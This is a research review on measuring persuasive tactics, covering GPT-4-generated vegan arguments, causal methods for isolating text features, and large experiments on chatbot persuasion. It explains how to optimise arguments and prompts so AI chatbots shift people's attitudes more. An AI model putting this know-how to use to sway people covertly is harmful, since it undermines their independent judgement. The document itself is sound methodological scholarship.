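Arguments did better when they were about the resources meat production wastes, health benefits or what one person's choices can achieve. Those about moral justifications for eating meat or animals as an oppressed group did worse, as did replies to critics of veganism. Arguments about suffering and compassion did neither better nor worse.

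The researchers chose these names, which can be misleading. "Morals, ethics and justifications" covers the morality of harming animals, but also historical justifications for eating meat and the role of social norms. Its negative effect might come from reminding readers why people eat meat, rather than from moral language in general.

The evidence for individual responsibility is weak, because its *p*-value is 0.042 and ten themes were tested. The regression also treats the 505 arguments as independent, although each family contains about five on average. Suppose that within a family, loadings correlate at 0.8 and the unexplained parts of the strengths correlate at 0.2. The standard errors should then be larger by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.28. The effect of individual responsibility would no longer be significant, but the other five significant effects would remain so.

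Families cause another problem, because the researchers deliberately put versions of each original argument in both the training and the held-out data. This made the two sets similar, but the test therefore partly repeated the search. If one argument about wasted grain contains an especially vivid example, its versions will do well in both sets.

Length had the clearest effect in the regression. Each additional character added 0.0052 to an argument's strength, so 25 characters added about as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the resource theme. The researchers found that length was uncorrelated with the themes in the original pool, so length does not explain the differences between the themes. But rewriting an argument for the tests can change both its theme and its length.

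### Three tests on new readers

If the estimates are right, changing an argument's themes should change how often it wins. The researchers tested this in three further surveys on Mechanical Turk, with 400 participants in total. The table shows the share of comparisons each group of arguments won against other groups.

| Comparison | Group | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites against their originals | Resource theme added | 69.7% | 65.3 to 74.1 |
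| | Resource theme removed | 31.7% | 22.7 to 41.4 |
| Four groups against one another | Combinations of two top arguments | 54.0% | 49.9 to 58.3 |
| | Top arguments with more emphasis on their main theme | 51.8% | 46.3 to 56.8 |
| | GPT-4's own "most persuasive" arguments | 51.1% | 44.4 to 57.1 |
| | Top 45 arguments from the original pool | 45.4% | 41.4 to 49.1 |
| New arguments against their sources | Combinations of two top arguments | 48.5% | 44.3 to 53.1 |
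| | Top arguments with more emphasis on their main theme | 45.9% | 35.8 to 56.4 |
| | The source arguments | 52.0% | 47.4 to 56.3 |

### Adding and removing the resource theme

The most direct test of an estimated effect changed only the theme of wasted resources. GPT-4 rewrote 200 randomly chosen arguments that had little of this theme to include more of it, and 100 that had a lot of it to include less. The researchers kept 80 rewrites from the first group and 20 from the second, choosing ones whose loadings had changed as intended and that differed enough from one another. Participants chose between a rewrite and its original in 500 comparisons.

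Rewrites with more of the theme won 69.7% of the time, and rewrites with less of it won 31.7%. Testing both directions helps rule out that people simply liked GPT-4's rewriting. In log-odds, the results are 0.83 and −0.77. Suppose that adding the theme raises an argument's strength by *t*, removing it lowers the strength by *t*, and rewriting adds *r* in either case. Then *t* + *r* = 0.83 and −*t* + *r* = −0.77, which gives *t* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.03, so rewriting by itself made almost no difference.

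This reasoning doesn't rule out side effects that reverse along with the theme. Adding a point about land or water may also make an argument longer and more concrete, and removing one may make it shorter and vaguer. The researchers did not select the rewrites for equal length. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) change a feature of a text by altering a language model's internal activity, and they likewise warn that such changes tend to affect related features. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can make arguments for veganism more persuasive when instructed to add this theme, but it is weaker evidence that the theme alone is responsible.

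The test also covered only the theme with the largest positive estimate. Talk of animal rights had the largest estimated effect of any theme, and that effect was negative, but AutoPersuade did not test whether removing it would improve an argument.

### Trying to beat the best arguments

A campaign would want to use the estimates to write an argument better than its best existing one. To try this, the researchers chose 20 of the 45 strongest arguments in the pool as sources. GPT-4 combined the sources in pairs, producing 760 new arguments, and rewrote each source three times with more emphasis on its main theme, producing another 60. The researchers discarded arguments that had lost the intended themes or that the SUN model did not predict would be more persuasive than their sources, though they kept one of these by mistake. From the rest they picked 30 combinations and 15 rewrites, preferring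 those with high predicted persuasiveness and avoiding near-duplicates.

The AutoPersuade study also asked GPT-4 for ten arguments that were as persuasive as possible, without telling it anything about the survey. These served as a baseline, because a method that needs thousands of human judgements should do better than a one-line instruction.

In comparisons among the four groups, combinations won 54.0% of the time and the top 45 original arguments won 45.4%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 15.7). But the original arguments were easier to beat than their ranks suggest. The researchers had selected them using about eight comparisons each, so many of the top 45 must have ranked high partly by luck, which would not carry over to a new survey.

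The comparison with GPT-4's own best arguments avoids this problem. The combinations led by only 2.9 points, with an interval of −5.5 to 12.1, so GPT-4's arguments could be better. If the true lead is 2.9 points, a study would need about 19 times as many comparisons, or more than 18,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The published intervals are somewhat too narrow because they reflect chance in the individual comparisons but not in which arguments GPT-4 wrote. With only ten arguments in the baseline, a few unusually good or bad ones could move its win rate by several points.

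In another survey, each new argument competed only with the arguments it came from. The combinations won 48.5% of their comparisons, so they showed no sign of being better than their sources, although the interval allows for a small advantage. The same combinations had beaten the top 45 arguments as a group, perhaps because the 20 sources were better than the other 25, or by chance. Similarity to their sources cannot fully explain why the combinations did no better than them, because the rewrites with more of the resource theme were also similar to their originals and won easily.

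### Why average effects do not improve the best arguments

A theme's average marginal component effect is averaged over the whole pool of arguments. The top 45 arguments make up only 3% of the pool, so the average contains almost no information about them. Suppose that adding the resource theme raises the strength of the other 97% by 0.30 but lowers the strength of the top 3% by 0.10. The average effect is then 0.97 × 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.29. This figure is correct for the pool, but anyone who relied on it and added the theme to the top arguments would weaken them.

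The best arguments might respond differently because they probably contain the helpful themes already, and a second point about land use is likely to add less than the first. The regression cannot detect this, because it assumes that each increase in a theme's loading has the same effect. Saenger and colleagues did find it harder to strengthen themes that were already prominent and to raise the predicted strength of arguments that were already strong.

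Arguments are also limited to 280 characters, which leaves room for only one or two points, whereas the model allows the loadings of all ten themes to rise together. When GPT-4 merges two good arguments into one that short, it has to cut something, perhaps the phrase or example that made one of them work. Themes and length together explained 26% of the variation in the strengths of held-out arguments. Much of the rest is luck, but some must come from wording that the ten themes do not capture, and the best arguments probably have especially good wording.

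Selecting arguments by their predicted strength adds to the problem. The researchers favoured those with high predictions from a pool of 820 new arguments. An argument can have a high prediction because it is strong or because the model overestimates it, so the selected arguments will on average be weaker than predicted. The differences in prediction between new arguments and their sources were often small enough that such errors could account for them.

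A later check confirmed that these small differences were unreliable. The researchers found that 100 rounds were not always enough to calculate the loadings of new arguments accurately. With a more exact method, only 17 of the 30 combinations still met the selection criteria, compared with 87 of the 100 rewrites in the test of the resource theme. The results changed little when restricted to arguments that still qualified. The combinations' lead over GPT-4's own arguments fell to 1.3 points, and they won 46.7% of comparisons with their sources, while rewrites with more of the resource theme won 70.0%.

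### What the results apply to

Most of the ten features are themes, so they offer little guidance on other issues. Answering critics is closer to a tactic, since an argument on any subject can do it, but the study tested it only on veganism. The negative result might mean that rebuttals are unpersuasive in general, or only that these rebuttals introduced readers to objections they hadn't considered.

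Participants judged which of two arguments for veganism was more persuasive. The study did not measure their attitudes, and the researchers caution that such judgements may differ substantially from changes in behaviour. They regard the survey as a part of the method that behavioural measures could replace.

Paid online workers may also respond differently from the people a vegan campaign wants to reach. Workers could take the main survey more than once, so the number of people behind the 1,036 sessions is unknown, and a few people with unusual tastes who took it many times could have had a disproportionate influence. The analysis treats each session as if it came from a different person.

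Finally, the sizes of the effects have no natural scale, because doubling every loading of a theme and halving its pattern and added strength would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Dividing the loadings by their standard deviation fixes the units, but the standard deviation depends on the pool of arguments. In a pool where arguments differ more in how much they discuss health, one standard deviation represents a larger change in the text. The researchers are therefore more confident in the direction of each effect than in its size, and the table does not show that resources are 1.3 times as persuasive as health.

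### Setting the structure in advance

Two members of the team, Saenger and Stewart, helped develop a different approach in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. It criticises methods based on topic models, including the SUN model, for capturing themes much better than structure or style. Such methods can also find only features already in the pool, and they usually record whether a feature is present but not where it appears in the argument.

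The new system chooses an argument's features before writing it. It builds the argument in three steps, selecting a theme and a structure from a list for each step. When a step calls for an example, the system inserts "For example" and has the language model continue. In a check of 1,000 arguments for banning single-use plastics, a model found 96.2% of the intended structures and 93.5% of the intended themes in the finished texts.

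The researchers generated 5,000 arguments on five issues and had language models compare them in pairs. They could predict an argument's strength much more accurately when they considered the order of its steps and its combinations of theme and structure, not just which of these appeared. They then used these predictions to pick promising sequences that the system had not yet tried.

Arguments written to follow these sequences won 68.0% of comparisons with the top 5% of the earlier arguments (95% interval 60.9 to 74.8). They also won 63.3% of comparisons with arguments chosen only by which themes they contained, a method closer to how the SUN model works. Each comparison set used arguments of nearly equal length, so longer texts had no advantage.

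A language model judged these contests, so the apparent improvement on the best arguments, which had proved difficult with veganism, may not hold with human judges. The system had learned what model judges prefer, and the study's 288 human participants compared only arguments from the original pool. The estimates are also associations rather than causal effects, because the system's choice at each step depended on what it had already written. The researchers propose choosing the steps at random in future studies and measuring whether the resulting arguments change people's beliefs.

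## Separating a tactic from the features that accompany it

Suppose citing a statistic adds 0.05 to an argument's strength, and every 40 extra words add 0.10. If the arguments with statistics are on average 40 words longer than the rest, they will be 0.15 stronger on average. A researcher who only compares the two groups will conclude that a statistic adds 0.15, three times its real effect. Length is a *confounding feature* because it tends to accompany the tactic and also affects persuasion.

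Assigning arguments to readers at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but it does not remove this bias, because the arguments still differ in length. Recruiting more readers would only give a more precise estimate of 0.15. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, point out that random assignment removes only the confounding that comes from outside the text.

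### Comparing similar texts

If length is the only confounding feature, the researcher can compare arguments of the same length. In this invented pool of 200 arguments, each argument has either 30 or 80 words. The table gives the average strength of each group.

| | With statistics | Without statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 0.175 (90 arguments) | 0.125 (10 arguments) | 0.05 |
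| 30 words | 0.050 (10 arguments) | 0 (90 arguments) | 0.05 |
| All | 0.1625 | 0.0125 | 0.15 |

Comparing within each row gives the correct answer but is less precise, because each comparison has only ten arguments on one side. If strengths otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of the two differences has a standard error of 0.07. It would be 0.04 if half the arguments in each group were long. If every argument with statistics had 80 words and every other argument had 30, the researcher could not compare arguments of the same length with and without statistics. Such comparisons require *overlap*, meaning that texts with and without the tactic exist at every value of the controlled features.

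Blumenau and Lauderdale adjusted for length and six other measured features, but arguments also differ in ways that nobody has measured. Researchers therefore often adjust for an embedding, which stands in for everything else in the text. Let *T* be 1 if a text has the tactic and 0 if it doesn't, let *r* be the embedding or other numerical representation of the text, and let *Y* be the reader's response. The estimated effect is the average, over all values of *r* in the pool, of:

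E(*Y* | *T* = 1, *r*) − E(*Y* | *T* = 0, *r*)

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove that this equals the tactic's average effect under four assumptions:

- **One version of the tactic.** Each response depends only on the text that the person read, and the tactic has no hidden versions. This fails if "statistics" covers both official figures and invented ones, and readers respond to them differently.
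- **No remaining confounding.** Among texts with the same other features and the same representation, the presence of the tactic gives no further information about how readers would respond with or without it.
- **Sufficiency.** The representation keeps everything about the other features that affects responses.
- **Overlap.** Texts with and without the tactic exist at every value of the representation.

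They also assume that the label matches what readers perceive. A reader who skips all the numbers has not really received the tactic.

### Why a richer embedding can make the estimate worse

Sufficiency and overlap are hard to achieve together. A detailed embedding captures an argument's length, tone and subject, but it also captures whether the argument contains statistics. Arguments with nearly identical embeddings will then either all contain statistics or all lack them, so there are no similar arguments with and without statistics to compare.

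Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how many comparable texts can remain. Let *R* be the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts from the representation whether a text has the tactic. Then the share of texts whose probability of having the tactic lies between α and 1 − α is at most *R*/α. For example, if the best classifier errs 1% of the time, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which is at most 30 in a pool of 300 arguments.

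If a text has a 30% probability of containing the tactic, the best guess is that it doesn't, and this guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. Similarly, the best guess about any text with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If more than 10% of the texts were in this range, even the best possible classifier would be wrong more than 1% of the time. Nobody can observe the best possible classifier, but it must be at least as accurate as any classifier a researcher trains. If a trained classifier is right about 99% of new texts, the researcher should therefore expect very little overlap.

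A representation that captures the confounding features will predict the tactic to some extent, because those features predict it. In the pool of 200 arguments, length alone identifies the arguments with statistics 90% of the time, and the researcher has to adjust for length. The representation becomes a problem when it predicts the tactic better than the confounding features do.

Lin and colleagues offer a way to weigh the features a representation omits against the overlap it destroys. They show that the bias from omitted features is at most σ × ν × *C*, where σ is the typical error in predicting responses, ν grows as overlap gets worse, and *C* is the researcher's assumption about how much the omitted features matter. For an average over the whole pool, ν is 2 if every text has a 50% probability of containing the tactic, 3.3 if the probabilities are all 10% or 90%, and 10 if they are all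 1% or 99%. If a richer embedding moves the probabilities from 10% and 90% to 1% and 99%, it has to reduce σ × *C* by two-thirds to keep the limit on the bias the same. Better prediction alone is unlikely to do this, because part of σ comes from differences between readers that no embedding of the text can predict.

When overlap fails for only some texts, a researcher can ask a narrower question. Suppose every argument with statistics is long, while those without statistics vary in length. The researcher cannot estimate what statistics would add to a short argument, but can estimate how much they add to the arguments that have them.

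### Three remedies

Three methods try to adjust for the confounding features while keeping information about the tactic out of the representation. They differ in whether people or computers supplied the responses used to test them.

| Method | How it hides the tactic | Tests with simulated responses | Tests with real responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the tactic's defining words while a network learns the representation | Artificial documents and product reviews | Companies' handling of complaints |
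| Steering and residualising | Subtracts what the tactic predicts from the embedding | Model-written comments and replies | None |
| The generating model's internal representation | Learns a summary that predicts responses but is not trained to predict the tactic | Model-written biographies | Survey respondents in two studies |

### Masking the words that define the tactic

Neubrander and colleagues hide the tactic before a network learns to represent the texts.

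1. List the words that define the tactic.
2. Delete them from every text, or replace each with a blank marker.
3. Train a network on the masked texts to predict both the response and the presence of the tactic.
4. On new texts, compare the predicted responses with and without the tactic, holding the representation fixed.

For example, the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" become "I ___ this book!" and "I ___ this movie!" The network can still learn that one product is a book and the other a film, which may affect sales, but it can no longer use "loved" and "hated" to tell the reviews apart. Because the words that define the tactic are hidden, training the network to predict the tactic makes it rely on the features that accompany the tactic, which are the ones the researcher needs.

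Deleting the words guarantees that overlap is at least as good as it would be if the researcher could measure the confounding features directly, provided the masked text contains no information about the tactic beyond what those features contain. Deletion suits methods that ignore word order. Language models depend on word order, so for them the researchers replace the words with blank markers. These markers can themselves reveal the tactic if only texts with the tactic have them. The researchers therefore train the network on masked texts but apply it to the original ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover this version.

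The researchers first tested deletion on 1,000 sets of artificial documents in which the true effect was 0.5. They compared deletion with using the full representation and with LEACE, a method that erases everything in a representation that linearly predicts the tactic. The table shows results for one of their three ways of calculating the effect.

| Adjustment | Average error | Texts with a probability outside 0.1–0.9 |
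|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – |
| Full representation | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| Representation after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Masked representation | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE restored overlap but did no better than making no adjustment, because it erased the confounding features along with the tactic.

The next test used about 13,500 real Amazon reviews with simulated responses and compared positive with negative wording. When confounding was strong, masking reduced the average error from 1.06 to 0.07 for a numerical response, but only from 0.23 to 0.10 for a yes-or-no response. This test favoured masking because the researchers took the simulated confounding features from the masked texts, so those texts were certain to contain them. Masked versions of real arguments might not contain all the confounding features.

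The researchers also analysed 8,000 real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Companies responded on time to hedged complaints 3.3 percentage points less often than to confident ones. With masking, the difference shrank to 0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to 2.3). The true effect is unknown, and whether a company responds on time is very different from what a reader thinks of an argument.

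Masking works well for tactics that a list of words can define, such as hedging. It works less well for statistics, because hiding the figures in "a 20% tax would raise about £1 billion" leaves "a ___ tax would raise about ___", which still suggests that numbers are missing. It can't hide a personal story, because no particular words define one.

### Steering a model and removing the tactic from the embedding

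Feldman and colleagues both create the texts and adjust for their differences.

1. Choose a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's internal activity, such as insults.
2. While the model writes, push its activity *a* in the direction *w* that represents the feature: *a*′ = *a* + α‖*a*‖*w*. Here ‖*a*‖ is the size of the activity and α sets the strength of the push.
3. Measure how strongly each finished text expresses the feature, and compare the top fifth of texts with the bottom fifth.
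4. Predict each number in a text's embedding from whether the text is in the top or bottom group, and subtract the prediction. This is called *residualising*.
5. Adjust for what remains of the embedding.

An example from the study shows why adjustment is necessary. A resident asked a city council to ban leaf blowers, and the model replied as a council member while the researchers steered it towards insults. With α at 0, the reply supported the ban. At 0.2, it objected that a ban could hurt businesses, and at 0.5 it insulted the resident. A reader who disliked the last reply might have disliked its tone or its lack of support for the ban.

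Residualising can remove the confounding features as well as the tactic. In the pool of 200 arguments, those with statistics average 75 words and the others average 35. Subtracting each group's average changes the length of an 80-word argument to +5 if it has statistics and +45 if it doesn't. Both groups then average zero, so a regression that adjusts for these new lengths gives an effect of 0.15, the same as with no adjustment. LEACE failed for the same reason.

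Feldman and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is at most 2*L*δ, where δ is how much the other features still differ between texts with and without the tactic after adjustment, and *L* is the most that responses can change per unit of difference. In the example, δ is 40 words and *L* is 0.0025 per word, so the limit is 0.20, and the actual bias is 0.10. If steering had made the texts only 4 words longer, the bias would be 0.01. The method therefore depends on steering that changes little besides the tactic.

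The researchers tested the method on 607,500 steered texts, based on remarks at council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. The true effect was 5. Adjusting for the full embeddings gave an average error of about 4, and residualising reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on which language model wrote the texts. These figures exclude features that steering could barely control. For one model, residualising gave an average error of 379 on those features, though a simpler version that drops only the embedding's main dimension remained stable.

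The researchers simulated all these responses from the residualised embeddings, so anything that residualising removed could affect the responses only through the tactic itself. This is like testing the method on readers who don't care that arguments with statistics are longer on average. The results are good evidence that adjusting for full embeddings does harm, but weak evidence that residualising corrects for confounding.

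### Using the generating model's internal representation

An ordinary embedding may miss features that affect readers. Imai and Nakamura avoid this by using the internal representation from which a language model produced the text. With randomness turned off, this representation determines the text completely, so it must contain every confounding feature. It also contains the tactic, so researchers cannot adjust for the representation directly.

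1. Have an open model write the texts or repeat existing ones word for word, and save its internal representation of each. For the version of Llama 3 used in the study, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Label the texts for the tactic, show them to randomly chosen people and record the responses.
3. Train a network to condense the representation into a summary, called a *deconfounder*, and to predict responses from it. The network makes separate predictions for texts with and without the tactic.
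4. Estimate the probability that each text has the tactic, using only the summary.
5. Combine the predictions and probabilities into an estimate of the effect.

The network predicts the two kinds of text separately, so the summary does not need to record which kind a text is. Two older methods, which use embeddings from the language model BERT, also train the representation to predict the tactic from the unmasked text, and this destroys overlap.

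In step 5, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the predicted responses to a text with and without the tactic, and let π be its estimated probability of having the tactic. The estimated effect is the average over all texts of:

μ₁ − μ₀ + *T*(*Y* − μ₁)/π − (1 − *T*)(*Y* − μ₀)/(1 − π)

The last two terms correct for errors in the predictions. Suppose a text has the tactic, the predictions are 60 with it and 55 without it, and the reader's response is 64. If π is 0.8, the text contributes 5 + 4/0.8 = 10. If π is 0.01, it contributes 5 + 4/0.01 = 405. A few texts with extreme probabilities can therefore ruin an estimate, which is why overlap matters.

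The method's main assumption is *separability*, which means that the tactic can change while the confounding features stay the same. Imai and Nakamura tested a case where this holds and one where it fails, using 4,000 model-written biographies of politicians and simulated responses. The feature of interest was a military background in the separable case and, in the inseparable case, a topic that shared many words with a confounding topic. The true effect was between 10 and 20. The table gives average errors.

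| Confounding | Separable: no adjustment | Separable: their method | Not separable: no adjustment | Not separable: their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.6 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Moderate | 8.0 | −1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 44.0 | 76.3 |

When the features could be separated from the tactic, the method removed most of the bias, although with strong confounding the remaining error was about as large as the effect itself. When they could not be separated, the method did worse than no adjustment, and its 95% intervals never contained the true effect. The researchers could detect this failure because many of the estimated probabilities were close to zero.

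They then used data from human respondents, starting with 5,291 ratings of congressional candidates' biographies from Fong and Grimmer's experiment. They estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). The two BERT methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7. All the probabilities estimated by these two methods were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so the loss of overlap also occurs with data from real readers. The 4.9 estimate is more plausible than the other two, but it is unconfirmed because nobody knows the true effect.

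A later experiment by Fong and Grimmer provides a better check. About 2,000 people in 2019 and another 2,000 in 2020 read a text about protests in Hong Kong, then rated how strongly they agreed that the US government should support the protesters. The researchers wrote about 15 passages on each of seven subjects, such as US commitments to Hong Kong or the protesters' bravery. They built each text by combining two or three passages at random, so an ordinary regression on the seven subjects should come close to the true effects. The table shows the estimated effect of mentioning US commitments, in points out of 100.

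| Method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the seven subjects | 5.2 (1.8 to 8.6) | 2.7 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| Imai and Nakamura's method | 6.2 (2.8 to 9.6) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| BERT, predicted responses only | 26.6 (25.5 to 27.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| BERT, responses and probabilities | 24.4 (20.2 to 28.6) | 2.8 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

Imai and Nakamura's method produced results close to the regression's both times, while the BERT methods were far off in 2019. Because the random combinations had already removed most of the confounding, the experiment shows that the method adds little bias but gives less evidence about how much confounding it can remove.

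A researcher creating a new pool of arguments can follow the design of the Hong Kong experiment by writing several passages for each tactic and theme and combining them at random, so that no tactic regularly accompanies another feature. Researchers can also prompt a model to rewrite arguments for the same purpose, but the model may change features other than the tactic.

### Searching for features that a writer can change

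All three remedies estimate the effect of a feature that the researcher has already chosen. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) instead searches for the feature with the largest effect, among those that a writer could change. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants to attract more students cannot turn a statistics course into a chemistry course, but can make the course description less formal.

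The method first divides a text's embedding into content, which must stay fixed, and style, which may change. It then predicts the response from the content and the context, and trains a network to score each text's style. The training maximises the average of *f* × (*Y* − *m*), where *f* is the score, *Y* the actual response and *m* the predicted one, so texts that get a higher response than predicted get high scores. The researcher reads texts with high and low scores to work out which feature of style the score measures. The method can also revise a text by changing its style to raise the score and converting the result back into words.

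Content is difficult to separate from style. Wibisono and Wang tested two existing style embeddings on simple reviews of food and drink. The embeddings were supposed to represent style, but a classifier could use them to tell food reviews from drink reviews 96% to 97% of the time. So they trained their own way of separating the two, using pairs of texts that shared either content or style.

The main test on text used simulated responses that depended on how formal an online comment was. On new texts, the feature the method found scored 1.4. Perfect knowledge of formality would score 2.0, and the best division by topic scored 0.24. Ten rounds of revision raised the average formality of comments from about 0.2 to nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In other simulations, formality helped in advice threads and hurt in casual ones, and the method usually revised comments in the right direction for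 each. No human readers responded to the revised texts, so we don't know whether such revisions would persuade anyone.

The method also relies on the strong assumption that confounding is absent, meaning that among texts with the same content and context, those with high and low scores do not differ systematically in their other features. If formal comments are also longer, the method estimates the effect of what Wibisono and Wang call a "bundled policy", in which formality and length change together.

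### Tactics that cannot change alone

Better statistics cannot separate two features when changing one necessarily changes the other. Imai and Nakamura illustrate this with short sentences. A writer can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing the occupation. But changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so no natural pair of sentences would show the effect of the title separately from the effect of the pronoun.

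Adding evidence presents the same difficulty, because evidence gives readers information. The invented argument "The tax would raise £1 billion a year for schools" could be rewritten without the statistic in several ways, and comparing the original with each version would measure a different effect.

| Version without the statistic | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The tax would raise money for schools. | The figure and the news that the sum is large |
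| The tax would raise a huge sum every year for schools. | An exact figure instead of a vague one |
| The tax would raise money for schools and reduce tooth decay. | A figure instead of a second benefit |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a statistic alone, because every statistic has content. Adjusting for more features would not solve this and could make it worse. If statistics persuade people by making a claim specific, then specificity is part of how the tactic works rather than a confounder, and comparing only equally specific arguments removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

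Lin and colleagues distinguish the *isolated effect* of a feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, from its *natural effect*, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. In the example at the start, the isolated effect of statistics is 0.05 and the natural effect is 0.15. Neubrander and colleagues explain that the natural effect can be measured without adjustment, by randomly assigning people to texts with and without the feature and comparing their average responses. But the result applies only to texts in which the same other features accompany it. If a different model's arguments with statistics were no longer than its arguments without them, the natural effect would fall to 0.05.

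If using a tactic necessarily changes another feature, the tactic's effect lies between these two. Suppose that stating a statistic takes at least 8 words, which add 0.02 to an argument's strength through length, and that the model that wrote the arguments merely tends to add the other 32. A campaigner who adds a statistic to a draft as briefly as possible should then expect its strength to rise by 0.07. If they have to cut 8 other words to make room, they should expect a rise of 0.05. A campaigner choosing between finished arguments from this pool should expect a difference of 0.15.

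## Which tactics work in conversations with AI

Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's instructions, but what the chatbot says also depends on each person's replies. In the largest experiment on the subject, chatbots changed attitudes most when they were instructed to provide facts and evidence. In later experiments, chatbots were much less persuasive when they could not use facts. However, instructions to provide facts and evidence did not make newer models more persuasive overall, and they were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition.

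### Assigning a tactic by prompt

To test a tactic in conversation, researchers write it into the model's prompt, for example by telling the model to use stories or statistics, and assign the prompts at random.

Nobody randomly assigns what the chatbot says, which depends partly on how the person replies. Someone who asks what happened after Mexico taxed sugar will get more facts than someone who replies "ok". Suppose curious people have long conversations with 16 factual claims and move 12 points towards the chatbot's position, while bored people have short conversations with 8 claims and move 4 points. Each extra claim would then be associated with one more point of persuasion, even if the claims had no effect and curious people were more willing to change their minds.

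Comparing the prompts' averages avoids this problem, because random assignment gives every prompt a similar mix of curious and bored people. But a prompt usually changes several features of a conversation at once, as a rewrite does with a text.

### Eight strategies on 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of conversational tactics, three experiments in the UK in which 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models for two to ten turns. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

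Each model received one of eight prompts at random.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing |
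| Debate | Use rhetorical elements from British parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt moved attitudes the most, by 10.60 points compared with the control group, while the basic prompt moved them by 8.34. When the researchers combined the experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, the information prompt beat the basic prompt by 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

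These data on tactics are unusually good, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, measured attitudes against a control group and covered hundreds of issues. A chatbot with no particular strategy changed attitudes almost four-fifths as much as one given the information prompt, so choosing the best strategy mattered less than having the conversation. Models that could choose freely among the strategies were less persuasive than models that concentrated on facts.

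The results apply to these strategies when language models use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling and deep canvassing may work better for human persuaders, since users may see an AI as less empathetic.

### Testing whether facts explain the differences

The researchers suspected that the information prompt worked because it produced more facts. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims the AI made in each of about 91,000 conversations, a measure called *information density*. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

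Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all conditions, which also included different models and training methods, the average number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in people's attitudes between conditions.

The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so 0.30 points is the effect of adding a claim to a conversation only if the prompts didn't affect attitudes except by changing the number of claims. That is unlikely. Prompting for evidence may also make replies longer, more specific and more confident. In deep canvassing, the chatbot asks questions before it argues, which leaves less room for argument of any kind.

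The comparison also covered only eight prompts. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the number of claims could account for anywhere from less than 1% to 98% of the differences in persuasion between prompts.

The figure of 0.30 points per claim can explain only some of the study's other results. In the conditions that the researchers' analysis identified as most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and moved attitudes by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. The extra 16.9 claims would account for 5.1 points of that 6.5-point difference. But a training method that made open models 2.32 points more persuasive added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for only 0.35 points.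 Most of that improvement must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as which claims the models made or how they presented them.

### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to restrict the facts and see whether persuasion falls. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to change their minds, and they rated it again. Of the 1,290 participants in the first experiment, 726 were in one of these four conditions:

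| Condition | Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counter the belief with reasons and evidence | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just the facts | Inform the person without trying to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| No facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

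Barring the AI from using facts and reasoning removed about two-thirds of its persuasive effect. When the AI only had to inform people, it built much less rapport but was about as persuasive, so rapport does not seem to have been essential.

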